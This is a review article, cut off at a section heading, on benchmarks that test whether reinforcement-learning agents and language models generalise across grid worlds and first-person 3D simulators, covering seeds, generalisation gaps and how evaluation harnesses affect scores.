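# Benchmarks for visual and affordance generalisation in reinforcement learning: grid worlds, first-person 3D simulators, and sparse and dense rewards

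## What it means for an agent to generalise from pixels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent may control a game character, a robot arm or a marker in a maze, and in much of the research its only information about the world is an image. Such agents can master the scenes they practised on and still fail when the walls change colour or a box replaces a ball. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, identifies this failure as a main reason why impressive results in games and simulators have had limited effect in the real world.

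Benchmarks for generalisation measure this weakness. Each combines a simulated environment with a rule for which versions the agent may train on and which it will be tested on. Agents that work from images are usually trained and tested in grid worlds, which show a small board of square cells from above, or in 3D simulators, which show the scene from where the agent stands. The training and test versions differ in two broad ways. A visual shift changes how the scene looks but not its rules or rewards. An affordance is what an object lets the agent do with it, such as pick it up, open it or break it, and an affordance shift changes which objects support an action or what the action does to them.

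### How an agent learns

At any moment the environment has a state: the position of every wall, object and agent, and whatever else decides what happens next. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a reward (a number) and a new observation. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, in this field nearly always a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

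$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

The observation is equivalent to the state when the image shows everything that matters. When it leaves something out, as it often does, the task is partially observable. In a maze, as the same overview points out, a picture of a door could come from many places, each of which calls for a different action. A single screen of a video game does not fully determine the situation either, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their network the last four frames in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

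The DQN algorithm estimates the return from each available action, picks the action with the highest estimate, and improves its estimates by replaying randomly chosen past experience. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), adjusts the policy directly and removes the incentive to change it much in any one update. SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic* by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), handles continuous actions, such as how hard to push, and maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

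The agent receives a sparse reward only when it completes the task. A dense (or shaped) reward also credits progress, such as getting closer to the goal.

The running example is a small task from *ASPECT*. Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) used a sparse reward to train a DQN agent to pick up a red ball and avoid a green ball in MiniGrid, a library of two-dimensional grid worlds.

### A family of levels

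An agent that always starts in the same room, with the balls in the same corners, can succeed by memorising a list of turns. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed sequence of game levels. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but presenting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

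The remedy is procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each level from a random number. The formal description of the resulting family is the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues proposed in 2015. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c))$$

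Here c is the context, which identifies a level and can be a random number, a name or a list of settings. C is the set of all contexts, and p(c) is the probability of each. S′, A and O are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. T determines how actions change the state, R is the reward, and p(s′|c) is the probability that level c starts in state s′. The function φ turns a state and a context into an observation, so in an image-based benchmark φ is the renderer. The context stays the same throughout an episode. Between episodes, nearly everything can change with the context, but the set of actions cannot.

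In a generalisation test, the agent trains only on one set of contexts, C_train, and is scored on another, C_test. In Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games built by Cobbe and colleagues, the training set is usually 500 levels, or 200 in easy mode, and test levels are drawn from the full range the generator can produce. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost all games, and needed as many as 10,000 levels before their test scores matched their training scores.

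The tests are zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the test levels. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how this differs from few-shot testing with a four-legged robot in a world of unfamiliar friction or gravity. The robot may try out the ground, revise its gait and start again in a few-shot test, but has only one episode in a zero-shot test. A policy with a memory may still adjust within that episode, which Kirk and colleagues' definition allows.

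The zero-shot rule restricts training but not what other information a method may use. When Palattuparambil and colleagues changed the target from a red ball to a purple box, their method collected the box 9.4 times in ten with no training on the new task, while a DQN agent with 50,000 steps of extra training collected it 7.2 times in ten. But their method also had a written description of the new task, captions of each scene made from the simulator's data, and a large language model to connect the two, whereas the DQN agent had only the image. Tests with and without this extra information are both legitimate, but readers could confuse them if both are simply called "zero-shot".

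### Four changes to the red-ball task

When only the walls and balls move, an agent may face situations it could have reached during training or ones it could not. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents in a four-room grid world from 40 starting situations and tested them from 40 new ones. In one test set, only the agent's position and direction were new, so it could have reached these situations during training. In the other, the doorways were also in a new arrangement, which made the situations unreachable during training. Agents that kept exploring for longer during training did better on both sets, although their training scores hardly differed from those of the other agents.

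Painting the walls blue changes only φ. The best action in every position stays the same, so any drop in performance must come from how the network processes the image. This is the cleanest of the four changes if it is made alone, but Palattuparambil and colleagues tested blue walls together with a new target object. They made the same double change in MiniWorld, a first-person 3D simulator, where a PPO agent trained to fetch a blue box had to fetch a yellow toy duck among wood and brick textures. It succeeded 3.2 times in ten, compared with 2.8 for the same duck among familiar textures. The new object was evidently enough to ruin performance, and with scores this low it is hard to tell what effect the textures had.

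A new target object, such as the purple box, is harder to generalise to. The box can be picked up just as the ball could, but nothing in training connected it with reward. The DQN agent never picked up the box in ten attempts, and never picked up the green ball either. An earlier paper from the same group, *MAGIK* (2025), reports a similar failure in an SAC agent that had learned to collect green balls but consistently left the red ones.

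The last change is to the reward. Palattuparambil and colleagues kept the red ball in the room but made it the object to avoid, and rewarded the purple box instead. The DQN agent picked up the red ball 7.2 times in ten and never picked up the box. Its success rate is zero, as before, but this time the agent navigates well and goes to the wrong object. This difference is visible only because the experimenters also counted the wrong pick-ups.

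The plain agent had no means of learning that the task was new, so it would be harsh to call this a failure to understand it. Biedenkapp gives a simple example of the difficulty in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ. A policy that cannot observe the context cannot tell which action is right. Similarly, if half the levels rewarded the red ball and half the green, and the images looked alike, any fixed choice would be wrong in half the levels, however long the agent trained. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the goal.

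Benchmarks have not covered these changes evenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state (mostly layouts and starting positions) and 29 vary the observation. Only 20 vary the reward, and 19 vary the dynamics, meaning the effects of actions, such as whether a ball breaks when the agent grips it. None varies the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that rearranging or repainting a simulator is easier than building one whose physics can be adjusted.

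### The generalisation gap, and why zero can be bad news

The most common summary of such a test is the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues define it through expected returns, which in simplified notation gives

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

where π is the policy, J_train its expected return averaged over the levels in C_train, and J_test the same average over the levels in C_test.

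A small gap between training and test return does not show that an agent does well on new levels. In an invented example, picking up the red ball gives a reward of 1, with no discounting and no other reward, so average return equals success rate. Policy A picks up the ball on 90% of training levels and 60% of test levels, a gap of 0.30. Policy B turns at random and bumps into the ball on 5% of both training and test levels, a gap of zero. B generalises perfectly by this measure, although A succeeds twelve times as often on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that in some Procgen games the gap was small only because agents did badly in both training and testing.

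A gap between training and test returns can also appear when the policy has generalised. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the ball is 15 steps away and 0.67 if it is 40 steps away. If the test rooms are larger and the distance grows from 15 to 40 steps, a policy that takes the shortest path to every ball will show a gap of 0.19, even though its success rate is 100% in both training and test.

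There is still a case for reporting the gap between training and test performance. Someone about to use an algorithm in a new setting may prefer a slightly weaker one whose performance drops less, because its training score better predicts how it will perform there. Kirk and colleagues accept that argument but recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. That seems right, and reporting the training score as well helps, since the gap cannot be interpreted without it.

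### Inside, across and beyond the training range

The difficulty of a test depends on where the test levels lie relative to the training levels. If the red-ball agent trains in rooms 6 to 12 cells wide, but never in one 9 cells wide, then a room 9 cells wide tests interpolation and one 20 cells wide tests extrapolation. Recombination, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, needs at least two factors. For example, if the agent has seen green balls only in grey-walled rooms and green boxes only in blue-walled rooms, a green box in a grey-walled room is a new combination of familiar parts.

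Kirk and colleagues give an example in which training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 is recombination, because the agent has seen each value but never the two together, and a test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation. Ndir and colleagues add that one test can mix these types by going beyond the training range in one factor and staying within it in another. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) keeps separate test sets for contexts inside and outside the training distribution, which is now common practice.

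A new width or friction value can lie between those seen in training, but kinds of object have no order. A purple box does not lie between a red ball and a green one, so handling an object absent from training always requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues rank this as the hardest type of generalisation and see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to manage it without prior knowledge from elsewhere. The plain DQN agent's zero out of ten on the purple box is what one would expect from their ranking, and the language model in the *ASPECT* method is one way to supply such knowledge.

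When a random seed alone determines the level, as in Procgen, the experimenter cannot easily tell which type a test level belongs to. Kirk and colleagues consider this the main drawback of purely procedural benchmarks, and favour environments that generate some features at random and let the experimenter control others.

### Two things called a seed

Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and experiments of this kind use seeds for two unrelated purposes. A level seed determines which level the generator builds. A run seed determines the chance events of one training run, such as the network's initial weights and the sampling of actions. Papers tend to call both "seeds". Cobbe and colleagues use level seeds to define their games and then report averages "across 4 seeds", meaning four training runs. Palattuparambil and colleagues ran all their experiments for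 five random seeds, which on its own could mean either.

The two numbers can differ greatly. The third row below comes from *TANDEM* (2026), a study of teams of agents that documents its seeds unusually well.

| Study | Training levels | Test levels | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, standard test | 500 per game | full range of the generator | 3 |
| Weltevrede and colleagues | 40 | 40 in each test set | 100 |
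| *TANDEM* | about 12,000 | 100 | 1 per method |

Testing on more levels gives a firmer estimate of how well one trained policy performs on new levels, but only more training runs can show whether the same algorithm, started from different initial weights, would produce an equally good policy. *TANDEM* states that its significance test over 100 held-out episodes compares the individual trained policies, and that its comparisons hold only for the single run seed that all methods shared.

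Different level seeds can produce the same level, because a small grid has a limited number of arrangements. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained each MiniGrid agent on a single level and tested it on 1,000 others, adding random noise to the observations because the set-up offered so few distinct levels. The noise makes every observation new, but the agent may still be tested on a room it has already solved.

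## How procedurally generated grid worlds are built and what they test

Minigrid, the library behind the red-ball task, started as a tool for graduate students at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In *Minigrid & Miniworld*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) name simplicity and ease of modification as their highest priorities. These priorities made the library popular for research on generalisation, but they also led to shortcuts in what the agent receives, which readers can easily miss when a paper is full of colourful pictures of the grids.

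### What a Minigrid agent receives

A Minigrid world is a rectangle of tiles. Each tile is empty or holds one object, which may be a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal square, in red, green, blue, purple, yellow or grey. The agent stands on an empty tile or in an open doorway and faces one of four directions. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. The actions are the same in every task, though many have no effect in a given situation. For example, picking up does nothing unless an object the agent can carry is within reach. By default, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the agent earns a reward only for completing the task, with slightly more for finishing quickly.

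An object's type determines what an agent can do with it. Balls, boxes and keys can be carried, and a key unlocks doors of its own colour. These rules are the same in every level, so an experimenter can use the standard objects to test an agent on something unfamiliar, such as the purple box, but has to change the code to test it on a familiar ball that behaves in a new way.

At each step the library gives the agent an "image", a "direction" and a "mission". The image covers a 7×7 square of tiles in front of the agent, including the one it stands on. Walls and closed doors block the view. The direction is a number for which way the agent faces. The mission is a sentence such as "go to the red ball".

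The observation that Minigrid misleadingly labels an "image" gives the agent three whole numbers per tile: the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. A grey wall, for instance, is (2, 5, 0), and the full observation is 147 numbers. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) warn in *BabyAI*, the project for which they built Minigrid, that this is not a colour picture. The coloured grids in the paper are for human readers. The compact code saves memory and speeds up training.

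A researcher who wants pixels must add a wrapper, which is code that changes what passes between the environment and the agent. The Farama Foundation, which publishes Minigrid's documentation, offers one wrapper that draws the whole grid and another that draws only the agent's view. MushroomRL, a reinforcement learning library, supports both the symbolic version and a 56×56 pixel version, and defaults to the symbolic one. EnvPool, which runs many copies of an environment at once, also supplies the symbolic code, and the BabyAI experiments used it throughout. Many "Minigrid" results therefore involve no pixels. The quickest way to tell is by the size of the observation, which is 7×7×3 for symbols and 56×56×3 for pixels.

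Whether the agent sees pixels or symbols matters for every change to the red-ball task. If it sees pixels and the walls turn blue, thousands of input values change, and the network must still recognise a wall. If it sees symbols, only the colour number for each wall tile changes, and the number for "wall" stays the same. The agent may still fail because the network may have learned to rely on the colour number, but such a failure isn't good evidence of poor vision. Symbols cannot represent a new texture, a shadow or a tilted camera. They also identify the purple box as a box and as purple, so the agent only has to decide what to do with it.

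Kirk and colleagues recommend visually simple environments for studying generalisation that is not about vision, because they save the computing power that image processing would need. Symbolic results become a problem only when someone cites them as evidence about learning from images.

Some experiments also withhold the mission from the agent. In Minigrid's GoToObject task, the target is one of three kinds of object in one of six colours, so there are only 18 possible instructions, and a code number can replace the sentence. More complicated instructions need a network that processes language. Some researchers avoid processing the instruction by using a wrapper that passes on only the image. This is harmless if the target is always the red ball, but if the target changes between episodes, the agent has to guess which object will earn the reward.

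### From a seed to a level

A Minigrid program starts an episode with a command such as `env.reset(seed=42)`. The function `_gen_grid` then builds the level from the random numbers that the seed produces. In an example by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, the function creates an empty grid, surrounds it with walls, puts the goal in one corner and places the agent at random. If later resets do not specify a seed, the generator continues its sequence, so each episode uses new random numbers.

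Seed numbers are arbitrary labels. Level 42 is no more like level 43 than it is like level 9,000, so training on low seeds and testing on high ones does not test extrapolation. More seeds also cannot add variety that the level-generating function leaves out. In the example above, only the agent's starting tile and direction vary. A 5×5 grid with walls around the edge has nine inner tiles, one of which is the goal, so there are at most 32 combinations. If all 32 are equally likely, then after training on 100 seeds there is a 96% chance that a new seed will produce a level the agent has already seen. A study could therefore report results on 1,000 unseen seeds even though almost all of those levels had appeared in training.

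Generators can also produce levels that no agent could solve, such as a maze with the goal walled off. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable but do not guarantee it. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote generators for BabyAI that produce only solvable tasks. If nobody has checked whether the levels are solvable, a success rate of 95% could mean that the agent failed some solvable levels or that the remaining 5% were impossible.

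### Three ways to divide the seeds

When the seed is the only control, an experimenter can choose how many levels to train on but not what kind of levels they are. Kirk and colleagues point out that the only sensible test set is then the full range of levels the generator can produce, or a random sample of them. They distinguish three protocols: training on a single level, on a small fixed set, or on everything except some held-out levels.

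Training on a single level is the harshest protocol. It is easy to set up in Minigrid, which has a wrapper that replays a chosen list of seeds. Failure is hard to interpret, because the agent may never have met the objects in the test levels. Kirk and colleagues use the example of NetHack, a dungeon game with a huge range of monsters and items. They consider it unreasonable to expect an agent with no prior knowledge to train on one level and cope with dissimilar ones. They knew of no purely procedural benchmark that used this protocol, although *Leveraging weights signals* has since applied it to Minigrid. A high score would be impressive, provided the test levels really differed from the training level.

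A small fixed set, such as Procgen's 200 or 500 levels, is large enough to learn from and small enough to memorise. It is the most informative of the three for comparing methods because it shows how much general skill each one gains from the same limited levels. A single setting imposes the limit. In a forum thread called *Selecting seeds during training*, an organiser of a Procgen competition explained that entrants would have access to all levels in the early rounds, which would not evaluate generalisation, and that a later round would limit them to 200. This limit made it possible to detect overfitting on the same games.

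Minigrid and NetHack experiments usually train agents on the full range of seeds, except for some held out for testing. The agent sees a new level in nearly every episode, so its training score is already close to a test score, which nearly guarantees a small generalisation gap. Kirk and colleagues say that this protocol mainly rewards better optimisation and tests generalisation only weakly, by ruling out memorisation. They still want it to become the standard for all of reinforcement learning, because researchers used to test agents in exactly the environment they had trained them in. When a Minigrid paper reports success on unseen seeds under this protocol, the safest reading is that the agent has learned the task.

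### Is the seed too blunt an instrument?

Suppose a generator randomises the width of the room, the colour of the walls and the number of extra objects. An agent trains on 200 levels and succeeds on 90% of them but only 60% of new ones. We cannot tell from the score alone which of the three factors caused the drop. To find out, someone would have to label every generated level by width, colour and number of objects, and then rewrite the generator to vary one factor at a time. This extra work illustrates the drawback that Kirk and colleagues see in purely seeded benchmarks, which make it hard for researchers to work on any particular weakness.

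The main argument for procedural generation is that it can produce many levels. An earlier benchmark divided the levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets. According to Cobbe and colleagues, agents struggled to generalise from the few levels available, and progress was hard to measure. A design team is unlikely to draw 10,000 levels by hand, but a generator can produce them with almost no effort. Minigrid runs at over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop, and Procgen at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. Kirk and colleagues accept that procedural generation is often the only good way to get highly varied levels, and 21 of the 55 environments in their survey use it. They favour a mixed design like that of MiniHack, a toolkit based on NetHack, in which a designer specifies as much of a level as needed in a description language and the generator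 fills in the rest.

The objection seems much stronger against Procgen than against Minigrid. Minigrid's generators are short Python functions, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed only 26 lines for a new task in which the agent follows an instruction to go to an object. A researcher can edit such a function to fix the wall colour and vary only the width.

BabyAI uses this kind of control in 19 tasks built on Minigrid. These are called "levels", although each is a family of levels in the sense used so far. The tasks combine skills from a list that includes finding a way through a maze, unlocking doors and following a sequence of commands. The instructions come from a small artificial language whose fixed grammar allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different sentences, and a program checks whether the agent has carried out each instruction.

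Three of the easiest tasks make a neat comparison. In the simplest, the agent must reach a red ball in a single room, and all the other objects are grey boxes. The next is the same except that the other objects can be boxes, balls or keys of any colour. In the last, the target also varies, and the agent must follow the instruction to know where to go. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues counted how many training episodes a PPO agent needed to reach 99% success, with ten training runs for each task:

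| Task | What it adds | Episodes needed (99% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | red ball among grey boxes | 15,900–17,400 |
| GoToRedBall | other objects of any kind and colour | 261,100–333,600 |
| GoToLocal | a target named in the instruction | 903,000–1,114,000 |

With more varied clutter, the agent needed at least 15 times as much training to learn the task, although the goal and the room had not changed. A benchmark that varied everything with one seed would not have shown this effect. The experimenters measured success on the stream of tasks the agent was training on, so the figures show how much training it needed, not how well it transfers to a different set of levels.

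They also tested whether practice on one task helped with another, this time with agents that learned by imitating a hand-written program. Agents starting from scratch needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations to learn to find a named object in a maze of rooms. Those that had first practised finding named objects in a single room needed 183,000 to 216,000, but those that had first practised walking through a maze to its only object needed 444,000 to 602,000. The maze practice may not have helped, despite seeming just as relevant, because an agent can do it without ever choosing between objects.

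### What Procgen showed

Procgen takes the opposite approach to BabyAI and randomises each of its 16 games as much as its designers could allow. The agent sees images of 64×64 pixels. The generator changes the artwork along with the layout and where and when enemies and objects appear, so a test on new levels cannot separate the effect of visual changes from that of layout changes.

Its best-known result is that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In the same experiment, Cobbe and colleagues found that in many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score. This was less expected, because in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. They think the variety of levels acts as a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

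Their experiment with a fixed sequence of levels was a warning about older benchmarks such as the Atari games. But the agents had to return to level one after any failure and rarely got past level 20, so they had in effect trained on about 20 levels, compared with 100 in the smallest set of the main experiment. The agents' performance did collapse on randomly ordered levels, but the experiment does not show how much of this was due to the fixed order and how much to the small number of levels.

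In experiments on Procgen, larger networks also learned faster and did better on new levels, while a small network common in Atari research almost completely failed to train. A difference between two algorithms' Procgen scores can therefore come from their networks, unless both use the same network.

Much of the work that followed altered the training images. Kirk and colleagues describe one method that automatically chooses the most useful alteration, another that blends pairs of observations, and a third that passes each image through a layer of random weights. All three raised both training and test scores on Procgen or on CoinRun, the first of its games. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning the games better, which the gap between training and test scores would not show on its own.

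Computing time has limited how often anyone repeats the full level-count experiment. One standard training run on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or 384 hours for all 16 games, and the experiment requires that time for each run on each training set. The easy mode cuts the time to about three hours per game. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 levels as a routine test because the full curve is impractical to measure regularly. They chose that number because it lies near the point where generalisation begins to appear.

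### What changes in the other grid worlds

What a "new level" contains varies between environments. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights enemies in a freshly generated world. Its score is the share of 22 achievements it unlocks. Craftax is a much faster version of Crafter that adds dungeon floors in the style of NetHack. In NetHack, the dungeon, monsters and items change with every seed, and a game can last up to 100,000 steps. MiniHack uses the same engine for short, focused tasks such as mazes and puzzles.

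XLand-MiniGrid is a publicly available grid world modelled partly on XLand, a 3D environment whose code is not public. Kirk and colleagues list XLand among the few environments that can vary the state, the observation, the reward and the effects of actions. Each task in XLand-MiniGrid has its own goal and its own rules for what happens when certain objects come together, so an object that was useful in one task may be useless in the next.

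| Environment | What changes between levels | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | layout and positions, and in some tasks the target | what each type of object does |
| BabyAI | layout, objects and instruction | what each type of object does |
| Procgen (within one game) | layout, artwork and timing | rules and goal |
| Crafter and Craftax | the world and its contents | rules and list of achievements |
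| MiniHack | whatever the designer leaves open | NetHack's rules |
| NetHack | dungeon, monsters and items | rules and goal |
| XLand-MiniGrid | layout, objects, goal and rules for combining objects | the available actions |

Kirk and colleagues classify Minigrid as varying only the state. That is too narrow for tasks such as GoToObject, where the rewarded object changes between episodes. Still, most of these environments rearrange the world but keep its rules the same, and XLand-MiniGrid is the only one in the table that routinely changes what objects do. A high score on new Crafter worlds is evidence that an agent can handle new terrain, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if wood could no longer be used to make tools.

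### Language models enter the grid

Since late 2024, researchers have also given these games to large language models with no training on the task. *BALROG* (2024), by Paglieri and colleagues, wraps BabyAI, Crafter, MiniHack, NetHack and two other games in a common interface. The model usually gets a text description instead of tiles or pixels, and it replies with an action each turn until the game ends. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page gives the example "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward". The page also explains the scoring, which runs from 0 to 100. Each attempt at BabyAI or MiniHack scores either 0 or 100. The Crafter score is the share of achievements unlocked, and the NetHack score depends on how deep the character gets and how much experience it gains.

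OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in the first tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it scored 78% on BabyAI, 33% on Crafter and 32% across all six games. Paglieri and colleagues found that several models of that time did worse when they received images of the game, which is a reason not to treat results from text as evidence about vision.

BabyAI has since become too easy for the strongest models. By August 2026, according to *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a simple agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions had reached the ceiling on four of BALROG's five BabyAI tasks. The remaining one asks the agent to pick up one object and then go to another in the right order. The longer games were harder. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMem*, list leaderboard scores from before the release of GPT-6, next to results for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, which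 they gave a set of files to use as memory:

| Model | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 ± 4.4 | 40.0 ± 7.7 | 6.8 ± 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | 55.0 ± 6.4 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 2.6 ± 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5 ± 3.1 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 2.0 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with basic memory files | 25.0 ± 5.5 | 7.5 ± 4.2 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with improved memory files | 47.3 ± 2.1 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 1.6 ± 0.4 |

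The standard errors (after the ± signs) are large because there are few attempts. MiniHack scores come from 40 episodes, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is 16 successes to 11, which could easily be luck. NetHack scores come from five games.

The more interesting comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same Qwen model with identical weights. Wu and colleagues had a stronger model read records of complete games and rewrite the instructions and file formats that the Qwen model used for its notes. In NetHack, for example, the map file had filled with thousands of duplicate entries, and the stronger model introduced a format that removed them. Such changes nearly doubled the score on Crafter and more than tripled it on the other two games. The procedure kept a revision only if it raised the average score on a fixed list of seeds, so it was a kind of training on particular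 levels, even though the weights did not change.

"Zero-shot" also has a different meaning in BALROG. A Procgen agent has trained only on levels that the experimenter can list exactly. A language model has not trained on the particular NetHack dungeon it is given, but its training text very probably includes guides to the game. New seeds prevent it from reproducing a memorised solution to the level, but it can still use general facts, such as that a key opens a door. BALROG therefore measures how well a model can apply prior knowledge over a long game, and it provides no training score from which to calculate a generalisation gap.

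### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make prior knowledge of the game useless. *Agentick* (2026), which compares benchmarks for different kinds of agent, describes it as a set of 135 interactive, turn-based grid environments, designed by hand and presented without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. Because there is no generator to supply new levels, the benchmark depends on keeping some environments private. Designing by hand limits the number of environments but gives more control over what each one demands, which is nearly the opposite of Procgen's trade-off.

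When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve all the environments and that leading AI models scored below 1%. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

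Both scores belong to the same model, run in different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and how it manages a long conversation. In the standard harness, which is the same for every model, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The adapted harness also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compressed the conversation when it grew too long. The adapted run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run, probably because the model did not have to repeat its reasoning.

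OpenAI had already made the case for retained reasoning and compression in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With both features, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

Either harness is defensible. A common interface gives every model the same conditions, as a comparison between models requires. But if that interface discards reasoning that the model would keep in ordinary use, the score understates what a customer could get from it. The same issue arises with a plain Minigrid agent, which sees only 49 tiles at a time. It is legitimate to give the agent a memory so that it can find its way back to a door it passed earlier, but any difference between its score and a memoryless agent's should not then be credited to the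 learning algorithm.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapted harness by December 2026. On the standard harness, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal also gives 72.56% as the winning score in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entrants had to submit open-source systems that run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built and subject to strict limits on computing power, so the winning score is not comparable with scores from either harness.

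## How first-person 3D simulators are built and what they test

A Minigrid agent may see only part of a room, but it receives that part as a map in which every tile has a fixed place and a ball looks the same wherever it lies. A first-person simulator gives the agent a picture from where it stands. Even when the task and rules are the same, the agent must work out from the picture what is in the room and where.

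### One room as a map and as a picture

In an empty room where each Minigrid tile stands for one metre, Minigrid encodes a red ball half a metre across as three numbers. When the ball is three metres in front of the agent, those numbers appear three tiles ahead. If the agent backs away another three metres, the same numbers appear six tiles ahead.

In Miniworld, Minigrid's 3D companion, the default observation is a colour image 80 pixels wide and 60 high. That makes 14,400 numbers, compared with Minigrid's 147. The size of the ball in the picture follows from perspective:

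$$\text{width in pixels} \approx \frac{H}{2\tan(\theta/2)} \cdot \frac{w}{d}$$

H is the height of the image in pixels, θ is the camera's vertical field of view, w is the width of the ball and d is its distance. Assuming for this example that θ is 60°, the first factor is 52. The ball is then about 9 pixels across at three metres, 4 at six metres and 2 at twelve metres. It covers about 59 of the image's 4,800 pixels at three metres and 4 at twelve metres. Minigrid's standard view reaches only six tiles ahead, so it would leave out a ball twelve metres away. The camera image would include the ball, but only as about four reddish pixels, which could equally be a key.

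Size and distance also become hard to separate. A one-metre ball six metres away looks as wide as a half-metre ball three metres away. The agent can tell them apart by where the ball meets the floor, or by moving towards it and watching how fast its image grows. Objects can also hide one another from the camera, as when a box blocks the view of a ball behind it. In Minigrid, only walls and closed doors block the view.

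The camera in this example covers about 75° from side to side. A ball two metres to the agent's left is outside the picture, although Minigrid's 7×7 square would include it. The agent has to remember whatever is out of view or find it again. If it faces a blank wall, the picture is the same whether the ball is behind its left shoulder or its right, so a policy with no memory must respond the same way in both cases. This may not matter much, because a policy that turns left whenever it sees no ball will find the ball either way. Success in a single open room is therefore weak evidence of memory, and several connected rooms make a better test.

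### Miniworld

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues build each Miniworld level from connected rooms that contain objects such as boxes, balls and keys. All the rooms share one flat floor plan, which keeps the graphics code simple, and they call the result "essentially 2.5D". Height affects what the camera sees, but the agent cannot climb or fall. The agent has eight actions, Minigrid's seven plus a step backwards. By default it earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, as in Minigrid.

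In Miniworld, a function called `_gen_world` builds the level. In the simplest example, it adds one square room, puts a red box at a random position and then places the agent. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed 19 lines of code for a 3D version of their go-to-object task. They also had to add the instruction, because Miniworld does not supply a mission as Minigrid does.

Miniworld can place objects anywhere on the floor, so two seeds will almost never produce the same level. This avoids the exact duplicates found in small Minigrid rooms, but moving a box by two centimetres hardly makes a new problem. Miniworld also has no standard split between training and test levels, so each experimenter decides what to hold out, and readers have to look up what that was.

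### Doom and Quake as laboratories

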